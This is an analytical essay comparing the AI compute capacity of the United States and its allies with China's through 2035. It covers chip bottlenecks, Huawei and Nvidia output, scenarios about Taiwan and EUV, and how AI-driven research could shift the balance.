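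The 26-fold figure assumes that chips are the scarcest input in the United States too. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said that the AI industry is short of chips, not power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Goujon and colleagues instead consider energy the main limit outside China. The figures support Wei's view for the next few years. At Blackwell's efficiency, 110 GW would run nearly 140 million H100e, several times what the allies will have installed by the end of 2026. Later in the decade, power could become the tighter limit unless new chips use it much more efficiently.

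Neither method is quite right, because inputs can partly replace one another. Good researchers find algorithms that need less compute. Economists often handle this by multiplying the inputs together, with each one raised to a power equal to its share of spending. The AI Futures Project reports that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. With those weights, China's research capacity relative to the American level would be

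0.038^(6/7) × 2.1^(1/7) ≈ 0.07

That is 7%, much closer to the bottleneck result than to the average. Doubling the number of Chinese researchers would raise it only to about 7.5%. Doctorates are a crude proxy for AI researchers, but the result depends far more on the weights than on the exact count.

The inputs also affect each other. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's talent gap comes from its compute gap. As Goujon and colleagues explain, a laboratory with few chips runs few experiments, so its staff learn less, and the best researchers leave for places with more chips. A graduate may therefore add less to AI research in a country short of compute.

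The bottleneck rule can also mislead when it is applied to shares of world production instead of the amount each side can obtain. The lowest allied score in Rhodium Group's index is 0.3, for raw materials, while China's lowest is 0.6, for chips, so comparing the lowest scores would put China ahead. But the allies don't lack minerals as long as China sells them. Their low share of world production shows how badly a cut-off would hurt.

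### The direction of the chip gap depends on the series

If chips are the bottleneck, the next question is whether the gap in chips is growing. Epoch AI's figures can support either answer.

| Huawei chips included | Nvidia's lead in 2026 | Nvidia's lead in 2028 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All memory in 2026, Chinese HBM only in 2028 | 25-fold | 100-fold | Wider |
| Chinese HBM only | 200-fold | 100-fold | Narrower |
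| Chinese HBM and low-power memory | 46-fold | about 70-fold | Wider |

The first row mixes two definitions, so it exaggerates the change, but the loss is real because Huawei is using up its foreign stockpile. The second row is consistent and shows how fast Chinese HBM production is growing. However, it leaves out the Ascend 950PR, which uses low-power memory and provides about three quarters of the compute that Huawei can make with Chinese memory in 2026.

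The third row includes the 950PR and assumes that Huawei keeps making 750,000 a year. Huawei would need to make about 2.3 million of them in 2028 to hold the gap at 46-fold. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that it plans to, although a severe memory shortage could change that. The ratio gap therefore probably widens until 2028 on the best consistent measure of what China can make for itself. It also widens in McGuire's high case, from 20-fold in 2025 to 50-fold in 2027.

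The absolute gap, which some supporters of export controls care about most, grows in every series. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy to widen that gap, with American industrial policy and foreign partnerships as the other half.

The ratio could change sharply after 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 is about a seventh of Nvidia's in 2028. If Nvidia's output grows by half each year between 2028 and 2030, it will be about 15 times Huawei's in 2030.

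### What catching up requires

To close a ratio gap, China's output must grow faster than allied output by a fixed factor each year:

yearly factor = gap^(1 / number of years)

To close a 100-fold gap between 2028 and 2035, China would have to gain on the allies by a factor of 100^(1/7), or 1.93, each year. Closing a 7-fold gap between 2030 and 2035 would take an annual factor of 7^(1/5), or 1.48. If the allies keep growing, China's own annual growth would have to be higher than these factors.

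| Allied growth each year | China's growth to close 100-fold, 2028–2035 | To close 15-fold, 2030–2035 | To close 7-fold, 2030–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 72% | 48% |
| 20% | 132% | 106% | 77% |
| 50% | 190% | 158% | 121% |

The last column is too generous to China, because the 7-fold gap compares Huawei in 2030 with Nvidia in 2028.

These rates are very high for factories. Under Goldman's forecasts for wafers and yields, SMIC would make about 2.2 times as many working wafers in 2035 as in 2030, or 17% more each year. If the allies stop growing in 2030 and the gap is 7-fold, Huawei would need another 3.1-fold increase, which it could get by taking a larger share of SMIC's wafers. The optimistic estimate of its 2030 output already requires roughly a quarter of them, so it would have to take about three quarters by 2035, leaving little for phones.

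The same method would not close a 15-fold gap. Huawei would need 6.7 times as much computing power from each of SMIC's wafers, but using them all would provide only about four times as much. The rest would have to come from better chip designs or denser transistors. Stacking dies wouldn't help, because a stacked chip uses more silicon.

Even if China matched the allies' yearly output by 2035, it would still have less installed compute. If the 7-fold gap in output closes steadily by then, allied output stays flat, and chips last six years, the allies would have about twice as much installed compute as China at the end of 2035.

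### Other forecasts for the 2030s

Bernstein is far more optimistic about China. According to AllMind AI's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, the brokerage thinks China could match American compute by 2035, or have more than three times as much if power shortages hold the United States back. Bernstein puts China's present compute at about 5 zettaflops (5,000 exaflops) and the American total at about 35. If these are 8-bit figures, they equal 2.5 million and 18 million H100e, which is close to the estimates from official Chinese data and Nvidia's sales.

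To close a 7-fold gap in installed compute by 2035, China's stock would have to grow about 24% a year relative to the American stock for nine years. But the ratio between the stocks is still rising, because the gap in new chips is much larger than the gap in installed ones. If the ratio reaches 15 to 1 in 2030, as it could even with an optimistic forecast for Huawei, China's stock would have to grow about 72% a year relative to the American stock for the remaining five years.

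Bernstein's spending figure, nearly $1 trillion of Chinese investment in AI data centres, raises another doubt. If China spent half of that on Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, it would get 25 million chips, or 12.5 million H100e, which is less than the United States has now. Prices per unit of compute will fall a great deal by 2035, but for American buyers as well. Bernstein also expects Chinese chips to go from about 25% to more than 50% of the efficiency of American ones, which would be a remarkable achievement without EUV.

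The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on export controls. With weak enforcement, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 that almost disappears by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expects a strong American lead that lasts until 2035 or later. The weak-enforcement forecast looks too pessimistic for the allies unless it includes large chip sales to China, because even implausibly large memory smuggling would leave Huawei's output at about a tenth of Nvidia's in 2028.

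### Rhodium's two outcomes for 2035

Goujon and colleagues describe two extreme outcomes, "Winning" and "Game Over", named from the allied point of view. The table shows some of their scores, with the allies first and China second. The last row shows the average across all eight layers.

| Layer | Now | "Winning" in 2035 | "Game Over" in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 3.2 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
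| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
| Energy | 1.3 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 2.6 |
| Raw materials | 0.3 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 0.3 / 3.0 |
| **Average of eight layers** | **2.2 / 1.7** | **2.6 / 1.4** | **1.7 / 2.3** |

Cooperation among the allies accounts for most of the difference between the outcomes. In the favourable one, the allies open their markets to each other, speed up permits for power projects and jointly fund mineral supplies outside China. They also keep Chinese chips out of sensitive products. Chinese makers of older chips lose export customers and build fewer factories, so Chinese toolmakers sell less and have less to spend on research.

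In the unfavourable outcome, the United States gives up export controls in return for minerals, and its partners each build national systems. These systems are too small to be efficient, so governments quietly turn to Chinese suppliers to save money. American power projects remain stalled, and Chinese toolmakers match foreign ones in everything but advanced lithography.

The reasoning depends heavily on market size. Goujon and colleagues project that consumption will grow about twice as much in China as in the United States between 2025 and 2035. A large home market lets firms spread the cost of factories and research over more sales, and the allies can match China's market only by pooling their own. This argument is strong for minerals, older chips and robots, but weaker for AI chips, because American cloud companies already spend several times as much as Chinese ones.

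The average and the bottleneck rule again give different results in "Game Over", where China overtakes the allies on the eight-layer average but still trails them in semiconductors. The scores are based on China having 25% of the world's capacity at 7 nanometres and below, up from 7% now, and half of the memory market. If a TSMC wafer has 2.4 times as many working transistors as an SMIC wafer in 2035, as Goldman's yield figures imply, the allies would still make about seven times as many working transistors as China.

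The scenario describes China achieving a breakthrough in EUV-class lithography by 2035, but its assumptions still have China held back by a lack of EUV. Both could be true if the breakthrough came too late to add much capacity by 2035.

China's share of factory capacity could come close to the share in "Game Over", Rhodium's worst case, without a collapse in allied cooperation. If allied capacity reaches a million wafers a month in 2028 and grows by 10% a year, China would have 17% to 22% of the total in 2035 under Goldman's main forecast.

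### Pooling compute in one project

National totals matter less for training a single model, because each country divides its chips among many companies. The AI Futures Project argues that China could offset part of its disadvantage by putting most of its chips into one national effort. The group puts the US share of the world's AI compute at 75% and China's at 15%. If China pooled two thirds of its share, the national effort would have 10% of the world's compute. The leading American company would have 15% to 20%, which is 1.5 to 2 times as much, compared with a fivefold lead between the countries.

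By the same method, pooling would cut any national lead by 60% to 70%. If the national lead rose to 15 to 1, the leading American project would still have 4.5 to 6 times as much compute as the Chinese one. China can also gain from pooling only once, and the United States could respond by pooling its own compute.

Pooling chips in a national project would make it harder for China to deploy AI widely. The State Council wants AI agents, applications and devices to exceed 90% penetration by 2030, which will take a lot of compute, and the project would leave only a third of the country's chips for everything else. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* points out that even if Chinese models are as good as American ones, the country with more compute can run more copies of its models and so has more AI workers.

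Still, having its chips scattered holds back China's models. Liang reportedly said that the largest American models use 800 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time, while Chinese developers can only use tens of billions because they lack compute. A pooled project could probably train a much larger model than any Chinese company can alone.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from an allied lead of 15 to 1 in new compute in 2035. This is roughly the 2030 gap in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei, assuming both sides grow equally fast after that. Each row changes one assumption, ordered from the largest effect to the smallest. The results are rough, and those for factories assume that memory production keeps up.

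| Change | Allied lead in new compute, 2035 | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese production stops | 1.5 to 1 | 10-fold |
| Allied unity breaks and China can buy any tool from 2030 | 3.4 to 1 | 4.4-fold |
| The allies sell China 15% of their AI chips | 4 to 1 | 3.8-fold |
| China makes its own EUV machines in volume from 2030 | 5.6 to 1 | 2.7-fold |
| A servicing ban costs SMIC 10% of its capacity each year | 26 to 1 | 1.7-fold |
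| China makes EUV machines in volume only from 2035 | about 12 to 1 | 1.3-fold at most |

**A blockade or war around Taiwan.** *The chips chokehold that could end the investment boom* (Thornhill, 2026) reports that Taiwan produces more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips. Without that supply, the allies would have a tenth of their normal output. If they had moved a third of production elsewhere by 2035, their lead over China would fall to 5 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. But moving that much is difficult. Finviz reports a projection that the United States will still have only about 10% of the world semiconductor market despite plans to spend $200 billion on plants by 2030.

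The chips already installed would lessen the initial effect of losing Taiwanese supply. If chips last six years and the allies start with a 15 to 1 lead in installed compute, that lead would be about 13 to 1 after one year without Taiwanese chips and 8 to 1 after three. Operators could also keep old chips running for longer. The allies would have some time to replace the lost production, though a new factory takes three to five years to build.

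China would suffer as well. Insurance Journal (2026) reports estimates that a war would reduce economic output in the first year by 11% in China, 6.6% in the United States, 14.7% in Japan and 23% in South Korea. According to Finviz, a 2022 industry study put the losses from a blockade at 16% for China and 11% for the United States. In *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), Chatham House expects such a crisis to be much worse than the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. China probably couldn't replace the lost chips by seizing TSMC's factories, because they need constant supplies and repairs from allied companies.

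China could also threaten Taiwan's chip supply without stopping it entirely. Goujon and colleagues consider the risk of serious pressure short of war to be elevated during Donald Trump's presidency, and they will watch for signs that China is gaining more control over Taiwan's chip exports. Partial control could let Beijing claim chips for itself without destroying the industry that makes them.

**Allied unity.** The second row assumes that the Netherlands and Japan drop their controls completely. SMIC could then buy EUV machines from ASML, and China could plausibly reach its goal of 600,000 advanced wafers a month by 2035, instead of the roughly 365,000 that Goldman's additions imply for SMIC. With EUV, each wafer could yield up to 2.7 times as many working transistors if density doubled and factories avoided the losses from 30 extra steps.

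A break this complete is unlikely, since the present dispute is mostly about servicing older machines. Still, the allies have reasons to drift apart, partly because most of them have little compute of their own. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Countries that try to build that share separately may end up with the small, costly systems of "Game Over". A joint European programme would avoid some of that waste.

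If China bought 15% of allied AI chips, close to its share in the scenarios where Nvidia sells it the B30A, the allied lead in new compute could not exceed 5.7 to 1, even if Chinese factories made nothing. Sales that large would make most forecasts of Chinese production irrelevant. They would also require Beijing's consent, and Chinese restrictions have so far kept out most of the chips cleared for export.

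Tighter controls have a smaller effect in this comparison because the starting point already includes a ban on most chips and on EUV. A servicing ban could widen the lead considerably if SMIC lost more than 10% of its capacity a year. If it lost 20% a year, the ratio would be about 44 to 1.

**Chinese EUV.** The start date matters because machines take time to accumulate. One EUV machine that processes 90 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time makes about 45,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 15 exposures, the machine supports 3,000 wafers a month. If China added 20 machines a year from 2030, by the end of 2035 it would have enough machines for about 360,000 wafers a month, nearly all of SMIC's capacity. If it started in 2035, it would have enough for only 60,000.

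China might build faster than that. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year, while ASML's early customers bought tens. There is also a small chance that a different technology will work. Researchers linked to Tsinghua University are trying to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and have reportedly received money for a test site. But commercial production by 2030 remains very unlikely by any route, and even success in 2035 would mostly affect later years.

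The scenarios rank differently once likelihood is considered. Sales of AI chips depend on decisions that Washington and Beijing could make within months, so they deserve more attention than Chinese EUV in 2030, which would require several breakthroughs at once. In any given year, a war over Taiwan is less likely than a change in sales policy, but it would cut allied production more than anything else would. An investment downturn would also shrink the allied lead, though it would leave the factories in place.

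### If AI does much of the research

All these comparisons assume that people do most of the research. Goujon and colleagues note that leading AI companies have begun to use their own models to speed up the development of new ones. If AI systems can eventually do a researcher's job, the size of a country's research workforce will depend on how many copies its compute can run.

In the table's simple example, China starts with 2.1 human researchers for every American one, in line with the doctorate figures. Each AI worker is as good as a human, and the United States can run 26 times as many as China, in line with new compute in 2026.

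| AI workers per American researcher | American workforce | Chinese workforce | China relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.1 | 210% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 107% |
| 10 | 11 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 41 | 4% |

China's advantage in graduates disappears once the United States has slightly more AI systems doing research than human researchers. After that, China's position is close to its position in chips.

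Adding workers speeds up research less than proportionally, because they also need compute to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project modelled a 1,000-fold increase in research talent, with every AI worker as productive as the best human researchers, and found that progress became only 25 times as fast. It concluded that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

That conclusion is too strong for research done by people. If speed rises with the workforce at a steady rate, the project's own result implies useful gains from adding researchers: doubling their number makes progress 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes progress 1.9 times as fast. The conclusion is right for a world with 1,000 AI workers per person, where a few more people make no visible difference.

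The same rule reduces the American advantage. In the last row of the table, the United States has 25 times as many researchers as China, but its research would be only about 4.5 times as fast. The true difference in speed would be larger, because Chinese researchers would also have less compute for experiments.

Some of the benefit would spread to China anyway. Companies learn from each other's published papers and products and hire each other's staff. The AI Futures Project expects such leaks to continue, which is one reason its scenario puts China only three to six months behind through 2028. A leaked algorithm would help China use its chips better but would not give it more chips to run AI workers on.

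AI could also help Chinese engineers build the lithography machines they lack. Physical tests would still take time, and the allies could use the same methods with more compute. But AI could help China more than it helps ASML, because China is trying to copy existing machines while ASML has to invent the next ones.

Timing may therefore matter as much as the size of any input. The AI Futures Project expected AI to take over research in 2027 or 2028, when Nvidia will probably be making 70 to 100 times as much compute as Huawei can make with Chinese memory. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if this happened in the 2030s instead. But even under Epoch AI's optimistic forecast for Huawei, Nvidia would be making about 15 times as much compute as Huawei in 2030.
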